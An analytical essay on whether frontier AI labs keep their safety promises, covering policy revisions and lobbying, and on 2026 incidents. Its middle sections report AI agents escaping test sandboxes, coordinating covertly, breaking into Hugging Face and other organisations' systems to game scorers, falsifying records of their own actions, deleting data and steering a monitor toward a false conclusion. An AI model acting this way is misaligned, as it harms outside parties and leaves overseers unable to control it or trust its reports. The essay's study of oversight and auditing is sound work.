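That argument is more awkward for Anthropic than it looks. If the company could not build the safeguards, the old policy would have required it to stop, and a promise to pause only matters in cases like that. Holden Karnofsky (2026), who led the rewrite, says in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable chance of crossing the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to have the required protection by then without pausing, potentially for years, or making sacrifices on a similar scale. He thinks such a pause would be a mistake if other companies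 carried on. Karnofsky works for Anthropic and is married to its president, Daniela Amodei, but his account is unflattering enough to be credible.

Karnofsky also argues against rigid promises more generally. Nobody in 2023 could predict which precautions would matter most three years later, and a company that committed to the wrong ones will waste effort on them. For example, the policy led Anthropic to concentrate on protecting its model weights, and he worries that the company neglected many duller security improvements as a result. Staff who think a rule is unreasonable may also follow its wording but ignore its purpose.

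Even so, he credits the old policy with helping Anthropic make its models much harder to trick into assisting with chemical and biological weapons. He believes Anthropic would not have got so far without something very like the policy, because the work involved many teams with other priorities and a public commitment gave them a shared goal. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, thezvi agrees that the safeguards became modestly stronger, but objects that Anthropic has given up hard barriers to releasing a model and will rely on arguments that seem reasonable to Anthropic.

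People disagree about how firm the old promise was. Karnofsky points out that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise it, particularly if other developers made no similar commitments. He accepts that many people thought the company had committed to pausing, and that Anthropic was responsible for that impression. A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* on the forum LessWrong reports hearing from Anthropic employees more than a dozen times that the policy was binding.

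Anthropic withdrew the promise before honoring it would have meant falling behind careless rivals, so the company did not break it. But people who joined or defended the company because of what its employees told them have a fair complaint.

The breaches Anthropic has admitted are minor. Anthropic's log of policy changes (2026) lists several from the policy's first year, including a round of tests finished three days late and some tests that left out standard methods for drawing out a model's full abilities. The company judged that these lapses posed minimal risk. It also extended the interval between tests from three months to six, which made the rule easier to keep.

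### A separate document for California

California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. According to Stelling and colleagues, a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, though it is unclear what counts as a violation. Anthropic has a separate document for this law, the Frontier Compliance Framework.

Anthropic says it has two documents because laws define catastrophic risk in their own ways, with specific thresholds, and it wants its main policy to focus on the dangers it considers most important. That reason is sensible, but California will probably find it harder to enforce a promise that appears only in the voluntary policy, which Anthropic's board can change after consulting the company's trust.

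The law also gives every lab a reason to promise less, since a company with a vague framework is less likely to violate it. The small fine weakens this incentive, since Anthropic takes in $1 million about every eight minutes at its third-quarter rate of revenue.

### OpenAI's compute pledge and staff agreements

OpenAI made its most specific safety promise in July 2023, when it set up a team to work out how to control AI systems much smarter than people. It pledged the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by then, to be used over four years. The team's leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team. Leike wrote that his group had sometimes struggled to get enough computing power. Fortune reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the team had never received its promised share and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests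 for more.

If that report is right, OpenAI broke its promise to the team, but it might still keep its promise to the public. The pledge covered a fifth of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023, not of what it acquired later, and the four years end in July 2027. Because the promised amount is fixed, it becomes a smaller share of the total as the company grows. If the total has grown tenfold since the pledge, that share is now only 2%, and OpenAI's other safety researchers may have used that much. Outsiders can't check this without OpenAI's internal figures.

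OpenAI's agreements with departing staff, like the one Daniel Kokotajlo refused to sign, became public in May 2024 when Kelsey Piper reported on them in Vox. Altman said he was embarrassed and had not known that people who refused to sign could lose shares they had already earned. Vox then published company documents, signed by Altman, that gave OpenAI the power to take shares back. OpenAI said it had never used that power, and it released former employees from the agreements.

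OpenAI broke no pledge by using these agreements, but they made it harder for outsiders to learn whether it was keeping its promises.

### Changes to OpenAI's framework

OpenAI published the first version of its frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, in December 2023. It allowed OpenAI to release a model only if the remaining risk after safeguards was "medium" or lower, and to develop it further only if that risk was "high" or lower. In April 2025 OpenAI replaced this scheme with one based on what a model can do and whether the safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk. It also removed persuasion from the dangers it tracks under the framework.

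The same revision added a clause that lets OpenAI relax its requirements in response to a less careful competitor. To use it, the company would have to announce the change, judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards stricter than the competitor's. The announcement would be useful because the public would learn that competition had begun to lower the standard. But OpenAI's safeguards could be stricter than a reckless competitor's and still be too weak.

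The panel for the Future of Life Institute recommends a different change. OpenAI's leaders can override the advice of its internal Safety Advisory Group, which reviews dangerous models. As long as they can, even a precise framework depends on the judgement of a few executives.

### Samin's case against Anthropic

Mikhail Samin, who regards work on more capable AI as deeply harmful, published a long case against Anthropic on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2025. He concluded that the company was untrustworthy and its employees should demand much stronger governance or consider stopping work on capabilities. He relied on unnamed sources for many of his new claims, but readers can check other claims against documents or named witnesses.

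Samin begins with a promise not to push the frontier of AI capabilities, which Anthropic may never have written down. Dustin Moskovitz, an early investor, came away from a conversation with Amodei believing that Anthropic had made this commitment. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had a similar impression from a conversation in October 2022, and Samin reports that a second investor, Nishad Singh, also had this impression. In March 2024 Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus and described it as pushing the boundaries of AI. Some employees said that holding back had been a strategy at the time and never an explicit commitment.

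Several people came away with the same impression, which is decent evidence that Amodei said something close to it, though he could have been describing a plan he later changed. The LessWrong commenter had raised the same complaint with Anthropic's staff, who answered that any promise about the frontier was vague and that people should hold the company to its Responsible Scaling Policy, which was explicit. Anthropic then withdrew the most important part of that policy too.

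Samin also accuses Anthropic of quietly weakening the policy well before version 3.0. In the original, Anthropic promised to manage its finances so that it could afford a pause, and he says this promise later disappeared without notice. The policy's changelog supports him, because the removal isn't listed in the detailed entry for version 2.0 or the shorter entries for the next two versions. He also says that version 2.0 dropped a promise to define the tests for each safety level before training models at the level below. Anthropic didn't record that decision until the entry for version 2.1, more than five months later.

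His third example is weaker. In May 2025, eight days before it released its first model to need ASL-3 safeguards, Anthropic decided that those safeguards did not have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing the model's weights. This was an awkward time to lower the requirement, but Anthropic disclosed and explained the change in the changelog.

Anthropic also had some departing employees sign severance agreements that secretly barred them from criticising the company, though it described these as narrow cases. The employees could not reveal that they had agreed to this. After the agreements became public in July 2024, the co-founder Sam McCandlish said that anyone who had signed one was free to disclose it, and that some earlier agreements had been unclear about this. Neel Nanda, who had signed one, replied that his had explicitly forbidden him to mention it, so McCandlish's account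 was wrong about at least one agreement. Anthropic now promises in its policy not to use such terms to stop people raising safety concerns.

Anthropic has partly met some of Samin's demands for better governance since he wrote. In April 2026 it gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of its risk reports and to approve the reviewers. An outside review is otherwise required only if a report covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic has removed important information from the public version.

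### Lobbying on SB 1047 and the RAISE Act

Samin's most serious charge is that Anthropic calls for regulation in public but works against it in private. His main example is SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that would have required developers of the largest models to write and follow safety plans. That July, Anthropic wrote to legislators asking them to remove a proposed state agency and most of the bill's provisions for enforcement before harm had occurred. It wanted the bill to focus on companies that had caused a catastrophe. After the legislature amended the bill, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that its benefits probably outweighed its costs, though he was not certain. Newsom vetoed the bill.

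The letters confirm that Anthropic wanted a much weaker bill. That is hard to reconcile with its warnings about catastrophe, because lawsuits deter the largest disasters least. But the letters do not prove Samin's further claim that Anthropic tried to kill the bill, for which he relies mainly on unnamed sources and on proposed amendments that would have given more committees a chance to block it. By his count, legislators met five of Anthropic's nine requests in full and three in part, but the company still did not formally support the bill. OpenAI opposed it outright.

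New York's RAISE Act produced a similar dispute in 2025. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, warned that the state could impose multi-million-dollar fines for minor violations, which he said was a real risk to smaller companies. The bill's defenders replied that it covered only developers that spent more than $100 million on computing power for training. Samin calls Clark's statement a lie. The statement was misleading, because most readers would not think of such a developer as small. However, a company can spend that much and still be far smaller than Google, and Samin has no direct evidence of what Clark believed.

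By February 2026, Anthropic was citing the RAISE Act and SB 53 as examples of laws that reflected the principles behind its policy. Its objections to particular bills therefore did not mean it opposed all regulation. But those objections did make it harder to pass two bills that Anthropic now has reason to welcome or to regret losing.

### Can leaders change their minds?

A defender of Anthropic can answer much of this by saying that its leaders learned from experience. In 2023 its models were little more than chatbots, and nobody knew how clearly tests would reveal danger or how governments would respond. A company that could never correct a bad safety rule would also be dangerous. Karnofsky, who was not responding to Samin, asks people to judge each revision on its merits rather than treat every change as dishonourable.

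The defender can add that Samin tends to choose the least charitable reading. He treats misunderstandings in private conversations as possible deception and hard bargaining over a bill as sabotage. People who feel betrayed by a company are also more likely to talk to its critics than people who think it behaved reasonably.

Samin's best answer is that Anthropic's leaders nearly always change their views in favour of fewer limits on themselves, whereas if they were simply learning, they would sometimes favour stricter ones. The pattern is suspicious, but honest learning can also produce it. If a company discovers that safeguards are harder to build than it expected, most of its revisions will loosen the rules.

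Events in the year after Samin's post gave some support to each side. Version 3.0 fits his prediction that Anthropic would drop a promise when it became inconvenient. But Amodei came to support stronger regulation. In 2025 he argued that state laws should focus narrowly on transparency, and by late 2026 he wanted binding rules on the pace of development. Anthropic also delayed a training run, though none of its promises required it to.

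Samin has therefore shown that outsiders should not rely on Anthropic's informal assurances and should read its policy changes closely, but not that its leaders are dishonest about wanting AI to go well. Their sincerity matters less for predicting what the company will do than for deciding whom to blame, because even a sincere company leaves outsiders depending on its leaders if it revises its promises whenever those leaders change their minds.

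### Which promises survive competition

The labs have mostly kept promises to disclose information. All 16 companies in the White House study reported their models' capabilities, which also helps them sell the models. When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to publish a sabotage risk report for every later model that was clearly more capable, and it published one for Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

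The labs have also kept some promises that cost money. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025 when it could no longer rule out that a model needed them, though it had not established that the model was dangerous. It could do this alone, at what it called a reasonable cost, and without stopping work on the next model.

The labs have a much worse record of keeping promises that could threaten their position. By the summer of 2026, all four of the leading American labs in the index had weakened their pledges to pause unilaterally. OpenAI reportedly did not give its safety team the scarce computing power it had promised. According to the index, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta also gradually reversed their bans on military uses of their models between 2024 and 2026.

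These cases are few, and none of them shows what a lab would do if a clear promise required it to stop while a rival was catching up, because the labs changed their promises first. Based on this record, they would most likely do so again. Anyone who estimated that the risk of continuing AI development was low because Anthropic had promised in 2023 to pause should now raise that estimate, or base it on the company's recent conduct instead.

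The record is more encouraging for a coordinated pause. Anthropic and OpenAI both justify their weaker promises by pointing to competitors who might not stop, and an agreement that bound those competitors would remove that justification. The agreement would need penalties much larger than California's, because a lab that suspected a rival of cheating would have the same reason to abandon it as it now has to rewrite its own policy.

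## What do the security incidents of 2026 show about the labs' competence?

A lab can want to avoid harm, spend money on safety and keep its promises, and still fail to control what it builds. During 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta admitted that their AI agents (models that carry out long tasks by themselves, using tools such as a web browser) had got into other people's computer systems without permission. Google confirmed a case of its own. These incidents are mainly evidence about the labs' competence, not their intentions.

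Most of the known cases happened during cybersecurity tests. Before releasing a model, a lab tests how well the model can hack. It switches off some of the usual safeguards and tells the model to break into a practice target. The test takes place in a sandbox, an environment that is supposed to be isolated from the outside world. Testing this way is reasonable, but it can leave the sandbox as almost the only barrier between a model that is good at hacking and the internet.

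### What OpenAI knew before the attack

OpenAI's August 2026 technical report lists several warning signs. In May, during training, agents that OpenAI had meant to keep apart began leaving each other messages, and by 26 May some of them had reached the internet. On the same day, in what OpenAI describes as unrelated research, agents used strangers' accounts on Hugging Face to create files there. An internal team noticed some of the messages and some of the forbidden internet access around that time.

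On 27 June a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to suspicious activity on its research network. Staff traced it to agents in a hacking test, which were communicating through an improvised message board. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue. A week later the agents' activity crashed software that many of OpenAI's research projects shared, and on 5 July investigators found that agents had taken administrator-level control of it. The investigators took the software offline, closed the weaknesses they knew about and warned the company that makes it. OpenAI restarted its hacking tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were on the internet again.

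The leaders who handled the July problem did not understand that agents had been communicating with each other, or why that mattered. But one team had seen the messages in May, and the on-call staff had identified the message board in June. To connect these observations, OpenAI needed the people who made them to tell the people in charge, not a scientific breakthrough. It had 46 days to do so between 26 May and the start of the attack on Hugging Face.

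OpenAI's technical report says only that some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), published the same day, says they "should" have. "Should" fits the facts better, because OpenAI resumed testing two days after finding an intruder with administrator-level control, which is a serious incident by any ordinary standard of computer security.

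### The attack on Hugging Face

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems that Hugging Face uses to serve its customers. They ran their own code on 41 servers, took full control of at least one machine and downloaded four private collections of code. They also used, without authorisation, a program run by a customer of Modal, a cloud computing company, and an account at another service that OpenAI has not named.

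OpenAI invited outside researchers to study the agents' behavior, and *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes what they found during six days at the company. About 1,200 agents sent each other more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had been stuck on impossible tasks. They attacked Hugging Face to learn how the test was scored so that they could fake a pass, not to steal money or customer data. They believed the scorer would check how they had obtained their answers. OpenAI's scorer didn't check this, so the attack gained them nothing.

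Some agents also worked out how to falsify the records of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsifications in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated. This is worrying because labs rely on such records to find out what went wrong. There was far too much material for three people to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that were often unreliable.

Their investigation did not cover OpenAI's earlier training incidents, internal inquiry or planned fixes, so most of what the public knows about who at OpenAI noticed what, and when, comes from the company itself. OpenAI's account is unflattering enough to be believable, but nobody outside the company has confirmed that it includes every missed warning.

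Hugging Face detected the attack before OpenAI did. It published a notice on 16 July and reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. The next day OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the breach had affected OpenAI's data.

Meanwhile, OpenAI's agents were attacking OpenAI itself. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they gained administrator access to part of its cloud systems and could read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. Staff did not start stopping the tests until a security alert on 19 July. On 20 July they found that their agents held the same credentials that Hugging Face had lost, and they told Hugging Face that day. They told the public on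 21 July.

OpenAI first described the model that did most of the damage as "pre-release", according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). In August the company said the model was a research prototype it had never intended to release. A safety policy triggered only by a product launch would therefore never have applied to it.

### What OpenAI changed

By 23 July, staff had reported shutting down everything running on this family of models. Six days later they found another version and shut that down too, which suggests that OpenAI lacked a reliable list of what it was running. It has since isolated its research systems more strictly and set clearer rules about who can stop or restart a test. For the most severe alerts, staff must now pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Under that rule, the on-call staff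 in June would have had to justify letting the test continue.

OpenAI also extended its monitoring of models' written reasoning for signs of cheating or sabotage. It now requires this monitoring for all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools. OpenAI says that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That estimate may be generous, since OpenAI improved its monitoring methods with hindsight from the incident. Still, OpenAI already used similar monitors on many of its training runs and most of its internal coding agents, but not on these hacking tests.

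The tests had a flaw that OpenAI could have noticed earlier. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any of its models before the incident. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the attack. OpenAI also later found that training had sometimes rewarded agents for cheating, which may have taught the main model to look for ways around its restrictions.

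In September, within weeks of OpenAI publishing these changes, another internal model got onto the internet without permission, which led the company to pause training a second time. OpenAI had responded seriously to the first incident but still hadn't secured its systems.

### Anthropic's four cases

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search the records of its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests that day. By the next day, staff had found six runs in which Claude models had broken into the systems of three real organisations. Anthropic notified the organisations on 27 July and told the public on 30 July. By then it had reached two of the three, and neither had noticed the break-ins.

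Anthropic's incidents had a more mundane cause than OpenAI's. An outside company, Irregular, had built the tests, and a misunderstanding between the two companies meant that the test environments were connected to the internet, although Claude had been told they were not. In the case Anthropic considered the most damaging, Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its name with the fictional target and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Anthropic later reported that the model had also deleted records, which its July post had not mentioned. In another case, Claude Mythos 5 put malicious code online, and 15 real systems ran it.

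The July search had missed some transcripts. In August, while gathering material for METR, which had agreed to investigate, Anthropic found a fourth case, in which an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems in January. Infosecurity Magazine dates the disclosure to 9 September. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no further cases of similar severity. The prospect of an outside investigation had therefore improved Anthropic's own search before METR reported anything.

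Anthropic also changed its explanation. In July it described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude had apparently believed it was in a simulation. In September it said it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude had written. After further experiments, it concluded that the models had been reckless and had interpreted the evidence in ways that let them carry on. When researchers reran parts of the Mythos 5 case with clearer hints that the systems were real, the model still attacked, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In a simulated version of the situation, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models.

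This revision counts both for and against Anthropic. Its July post listed reasons why its incidents were less worrying than OpenAI's, and it had to withdraw part of that comparison within six weeks. But Anthropic's own researchers did the work that undermined the reassuring explanation, and the company published their findings.

Some of the problems they found will be hard to fix, unlike a network setting, which a lab can correct in an afternoon. Anthropic's pre-release checks gave no warning of misbehaviour this serious. Its new live monitors reliably catch the behaviour, but another new monitor, which reviews transcripts afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 case because the model's reasoning led it to conclude that no real systems were involved. Nobody yet knows how to build a monitor that a sufficiently persuasive model can't mislead.

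### Effort in the wrong place

Anthropic had been paying attention to security. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a company-wide drive that began in early April, when the company moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy and stopped developing most new features. But in that drive Anthropic overlooked its tests, especially those run by outside partners. For those tests, it had mostly relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the environment. Checking the tests looks like an example of the duller security work that Holden Karnofsky feared the company had neglected.

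Anthropic had similar trouble with training. By the spring it was producing training tasks faster than it could check them, so in April it stopped changing the tasks for about a month. During that time it flagged more than 10% of them for faults, such as letting a model pass by cheating. Staff had dismissed some correct warnings about faulty tasks as false alarms.

To find out what such faults can do, researchers deliberately trained a model on 80 faulty sets of tasks. In simulations, the model broke out of its sandbox and attacked other systems. The experiment suggests that painstaking quality control is an important part of keeping models safe, and that a lab in a hurry will be tempted to skimp on it. It doesn't prove that faulty tasks caused the real incidents, and Anthropic found no single cause for the biased reasoning in the Mythos 5 case.

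A public body has misjudged these models too. On 4 August the British government's AI Security Institute reported that Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions online during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. The institute has no product to sell, so commercial pressure can't fully explain such failures.

### How long people waited to be told

On 18 June, OpenAI's agents also gained access to a portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September, and OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, acknowledged the case in October.

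The table gives the main dates, with the number of days since the event in brackets. The count starts from 11 July for Hugging Face, and is a range where Anthropic has named only a month.

| Case | Event | Lab found out | Those affected told | Public told |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Hugging Face | 11–13 July | 20 July (9) | 20 July (9) | 21 July (10) |
| OpenAI, Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | – | 10 September (84) | By October |
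| Anthropic, earliest of the three cases disclosed in July | April | 24 July (85–114) | 27 July (88–117) | 30 July (91–120) |
| Anthropic, fourth case | January | August (182–242) | By 9 September (at most 251) | 9 September (221–251) |

In the Hugging Face case and Anthropic's first three cases, the lab told those affected within three days of discovering the incident. Nearly all the delay came from the labs' failure to notice the incidents, which was a failure of competence rather than honesty but still left outsiders exposed. Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself, whereas the two organisations that Anthropic managed to reach learned of theirs only when Anthropic told them.

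The Medicare case is harder to judge without knowing when OpenAI discovered the access. If staff found it only in September, while reviewing old records, OpenAI was slow to notice the access but quick to report it. If they already knew in July, OpenAI withheld this from a government for weeks while publicly promising to learn from the Hugging Face attack.

Meta and Google also had incidents. Axios reports that in the weeks after the Hugging Face attack, Meta, like Anthropic, said its models had hacked real systems during pre-release tests. Google confirmed its case only after a press report. It might not have disclosed the case otherwise, so the known incidents may not be a complete count.

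### Is this how a responsible industry behaves?

The labs' defenders have a good argument. Every complicated technology fails sometimes, and a responsible industry publishes its failures, lets outsiders investigate and changes its practices. Anthropic searched for incidents that nobody had accused it of and published the results, though it could probably have kept quiet. Disclosing failures can damage a company, so doing it voluntarily is strong evidence that Anthropic wanted to do the right thing.

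OpenAI's first disclosure is weaker evidence. Hugging Face had already gone to the police, and the name of an OpenAI server had turned up in its investigation, so it would probably have identified OpenAI before long. The August report is stronger evidence, because no outsider could easily have learned that OpenAI's staff had seen the agents misbehaving in May or had decided in June to let a test continue. OpenAI published both facts the same week Alabama's attorney general subpoenaed it about the incident, when its lawyers might well have preferred to say less. But other states had asked it to preserve documents, so it may have expected the facts to come out anyway.

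Some of these incidents happened because labs were testing their models' hacking skills as a precaution. A lab that never ran such tests would avoid escapes from them, but would learn about those skills only after its customers did. This is a weaker excuse for OpenAI than for Anthropic, because OpenAI's agents first started exchanging messages and reaching the internet during ordinary training.

The August investigation of OpenAI was a real outside investigation, but it was narrow and did not assess the company's planned fixes. The Decoder reports that METR wants independent researchers to establish the root causes of such incidents, including whether particular training runs produced the behaviour, and to assess whether the developer's planned fixes would work. Airlines do not decide which parts of a crash investigators may examine.

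### Or does it show that good intentions are not enough?

A critic can accept all of this and still conclude that the labs can't reliably control their own models. When Anthropic published its first three cases, the programmer Willison (2026) wrote that the incidents were becoming "something of a pattern". The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned that two disclosures in nine days did not establish an industry pattern. That caution was fair in July, but after Meta's and Google's cases, Anthropic's fourth and OpenAI's renewed trouble in September, it is much harder to treat the Hugging Face attack as one company's bad luck.

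These failures are not fully independent evidence, though. OpenAI and Anthropic both removed safeguards from powerful models and relied on containment instead, so the incidents partly reflect a bad habit they shared. A shared habit is easier to correct than several separate ones, and both companies have tightened their rules. But it also reveals a weakness in Amodei's race to the top, because copying other labs' good practices does not protect a lab from a danger that all of them have overlooked.

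Labs run so many agents that even a very low failure rate per run is not good enough. In Anthropic's July review, about one test run in 23,500 reached somebody else's systems. We would call a person who made serious mistakes that rarely very reliable, but a lab that carried out a million such runs at the same rate would expect more than 40 break-ins.

Amodei shares part of the critic's view. He thinks the Hugging Face attack should not be dismissed as one company's failure, and wants every frontier lab to act as if it had happened to them. He fears that within six to twelve months a similar group of agents, no worse behaved but more capable, could take control of computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The warning supports his own plan for slower development, and the timescale is a guess. Still, it is unusual for the head of a company to write this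 about a rival's disaster when he could have used it to advertise his own product.

His rule is sensible, and Anthropic's July review is a good example of following it. But the rule works only if some lab notices its failure early and publishes it. If Anthropic had discovered its January case at the time, OpenAI might have re-examined its own tests well before July. Because nobody noticed the case, the industry learned the lesson from a much larger attack.

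Both sides are right, but about different stages of the incidents. Once OpenAI and Anthropic discovered an incident, they mostly responded well. They told people quickly, admitted embarrassing facts and changed their practices. They did poorly before that point. OpenAI missed or misjudged three warnings in six weeks, and Anthropic overlooked break-ins for months although the evidence was in its own files.

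Responding well after a mistake is enough when mistakes are small, because learning from each one makes the next less likely. Supporters of a pause worry about a mistake so large that no one would survive to learn from it. Avoiding that depends on preventing and detecting failures, and the labs did worst at those. Someone who estimated the risk of continuing without a pause at a few percent because OpenAI and Anthropic are careful should therefore raise that estimate, even if the incidents didn't change their opinion of the companies' motives.

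The size of the increase depends partly on how quickly the labs can improve. OpenAI's failures to pass on warnings are the kind that good managers can fix within months. Anthropic's newer models still misbehaved in about 30% of simulated trials, compared with 80% for Mythos 5. Reducing that rate to an acceptable level is a research problem, and nobody knows how long it will take. The drop from 80% suggests that the labs are learning, but they are also giving their agents more powerful abilities.

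## Can outsiders check what the labs do?

Most of what the public knows about the labs' accidents, training pauses and safety work comes from the labs. If outsiders can check those accounts, the public can rely on their findings rather than on its opinion of Sam Altman or Dario Amodei. But it still has to trust the outsiders and believe that they saw enough to find a problem.

The value of a clean report depends on how likely the evaluator was to find and publish a problem. Suppose a lab claims that it monitors all its AI agents, and a reader thinks there is a 60% chance that this is true. An evaluator looks for gaps and reports none. If the evaluator had an 80% chance of finding and publishing a real gap, the reader should now be about 88% confident in the claim. If that chance was only 20%, the reader should be about 65% confident. These numbers are invented, but they show why a lab gains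 much less trust from a clean report when it restricts what evaluators may see and publish, and why people argue so much about those restrictions.

### What can people check without the labs' help?

Anyone can compare two versions of a lab's safety policy, as Mikhail Samin did with Anthropic's. Anyone with an account can test whether Claude refuses to help with biological weapons. Labs have also let some outside groups test models before release. These groups usually send the model questions from their own offices.

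Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests miss some of the worst dangers. A lab may use a model internally long before releasing it, and the danger depends partly on how closely staff watch it. Models can also recognise when they are being tested. Apollo, which evaluates AI models, wanted to become an embedded evaluator, so it stood to gain from this argument. But the Hugging Face attack supports its case, because no test of a finished product could have caught a research prototype that OpenAI never meant to release.

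The table lists some claims that matter in the pause debate and what an evaluator would need to see.

| Claim | Can the public check it? | What an evaluator needs |
|---|---|---|
| The lab has kept its published policy unchanged | Yes | Old and new versions |
| A released model refuses dangerous requests | Mostly | The model, ideally also without its safeguards |
| The lab has stopped a training run | No | Records of what its chips are doing |
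| Training did not reward cheating | No | Training tasks, the model's attempts and saved versions of the model |
| Staff monitor the lab's own agents | No | The live monitors, a list of running agents, and what staff did about alerts |
| Nobody can steal the model weights | No | Security controls, access records and permission to attempt a break-in |
| Leaders follow safety advice | Rarely | Internal documents and private interviews with staff |

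The same kind of access would help verify a pause. For example, an evaluator could use records of Anthropic's computing to confirm that it has delayed its next pre-training run. The evaluator would need records from every company that rents chips to Anthropic, because a run could start in any of their data centres. The evaluator would also need enough technical detail to tell one large run from many small experiments.

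### Four levels of assurance

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed published plan for checking a whole company. Auditors would verify what a lab says about its safety and judge its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. The audits would cover misuse, models behaving in ways nobody intended, theft of models or data, and wider social harms such as addiction to AI. Auditors would examine the company's computers and management as well as its models, since a model that passes every test can still do damage if staff give it too many permissions.

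The plan has four AI Assurance Levels. At level 1, which Brundage and colleagues consider the peak of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At level 2, they see more private information, rely less on the company's statements and assess the company as a whole. At level 3, they take even less for granted, and at level 4, they can rule out any deception serious enough to change their conclusions.

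Brundage and colleagues recommend level 1 for all frontier developers and level 2, in the near term, for the most advanced ones. They say levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible and recommend research and trials to make them feasible. So even if OpenAI and Anthropic fully adopted the recommendation, auditors might fail to catch a lab determined to deceive them. Level 2 would be very useful to someone who thinks the labs are honest but careless, and much less useful to someone who thinks they are lying. It would also be a weak basis for a coordinated pause, where the main fear is that someone will cheat.

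Audit results go out of date quickly, so Brundage and colleagues want each finding to state the conditions under which it holds and to lapse when those conditions change. In a review of OpenAI's monitoring system last summer, for example, the evaluators assessed the system as it stood on 21 July. OpenAI was already expanding it while they worked, and the public read about the results on 22 October, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

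The plan in *Frontier AI Auditing* borrows some safeguards from accounting. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and observe a waiting period before moving between a lab and an audit firm, and standard contracts would make it harder for a lab to shop around for a friendly auditor. A separate body would supervise the auditors, as an American board has done for the auditors of public companies since the Enron scandal. Arthur Andersen, Enron's auditor, had also earned large consulting fees from the company. The paper's co-authors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, which evaluate models and would probably get more work if labs adopted the plan.

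### How an embedded assessment would work

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) sets out one way to give outsiders deeper access. Evaluators embedded in a lab would see roughly what its own risk assessors or senior alignment researchers see. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear plants, banks and slaughterhouses.

Charnock and colleagues recommend starting with the labs' internal use of AI. Evaluators would first test whether the monitors detect harmful behaviour and whether staff act on the alerts. This check might have exposed the kind of failure that occurred in June, when OpenAI's on-call staff received an alert and advised that the hacking test could continue. Evaluators would also try to get agents past their restrictions. Finally, they would look for deception and cheating throughout a model's development, and judge whether the methods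 that keep current models behaving as intended would work on stronger ones.

The evaluators would get any information they asked for unless the lab gave them a specific reason for refusing. They would work continuously and publish a detailed report at least every three months. A lab could remove sensitive details from the report but not embarrassing conclusions, and the evaluators would say whether the missing details mattered. A senior employee would have to answer for the lab's response, and unresolved problems would go to the board or a body such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust. Charnock and colleagues propose that the most serious unresolved cases eventually go to a government.

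Their evidence that this can work comes from two short trials. In March 2026, one METR employee spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's system for monitoring its agents and found several weaknesses the company did not know about. In the other trial, the inquiry into the Hugging Face attack, the evaluators could not question the model involved or directly inspect the relevant infrastructure data.

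One person found several unknown flaws in three weeks, which suggests that embedded evaluators can find a lot in little time, and also that there were many flaws to find. But an evaluator with a narrow assignment can also miss a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had broken into outside systems two months before the March trial, and Anthropic did not discover this until August. METR's employee had come to test the monitors and had no particular reason to look for break-ins.

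Labs have real reasons to hesitate. Evaluators may see trade secrets by accident, their findings may help people who sue the lab, and staff have to spend time answering the evaluators' questions. Charnock and colleagues suggest supervising evaluators, limiting what they can take off site and agreeing in advance how to handle sensitive findings. Neither trial lasted long enough to show whether labs with embedded evaluators have fewer accidents.

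### Who is inside the labs now?

The labs made their pledges in September but took longer to settle the details. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI published seven principles for outside assessors ten days after the pledges. One of them gives the company time to fix problems before the public hears about them. Such a delay is normal in computer security, where publishing an unrepaired flaw helps criminals. Less reassuringly, both labs had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

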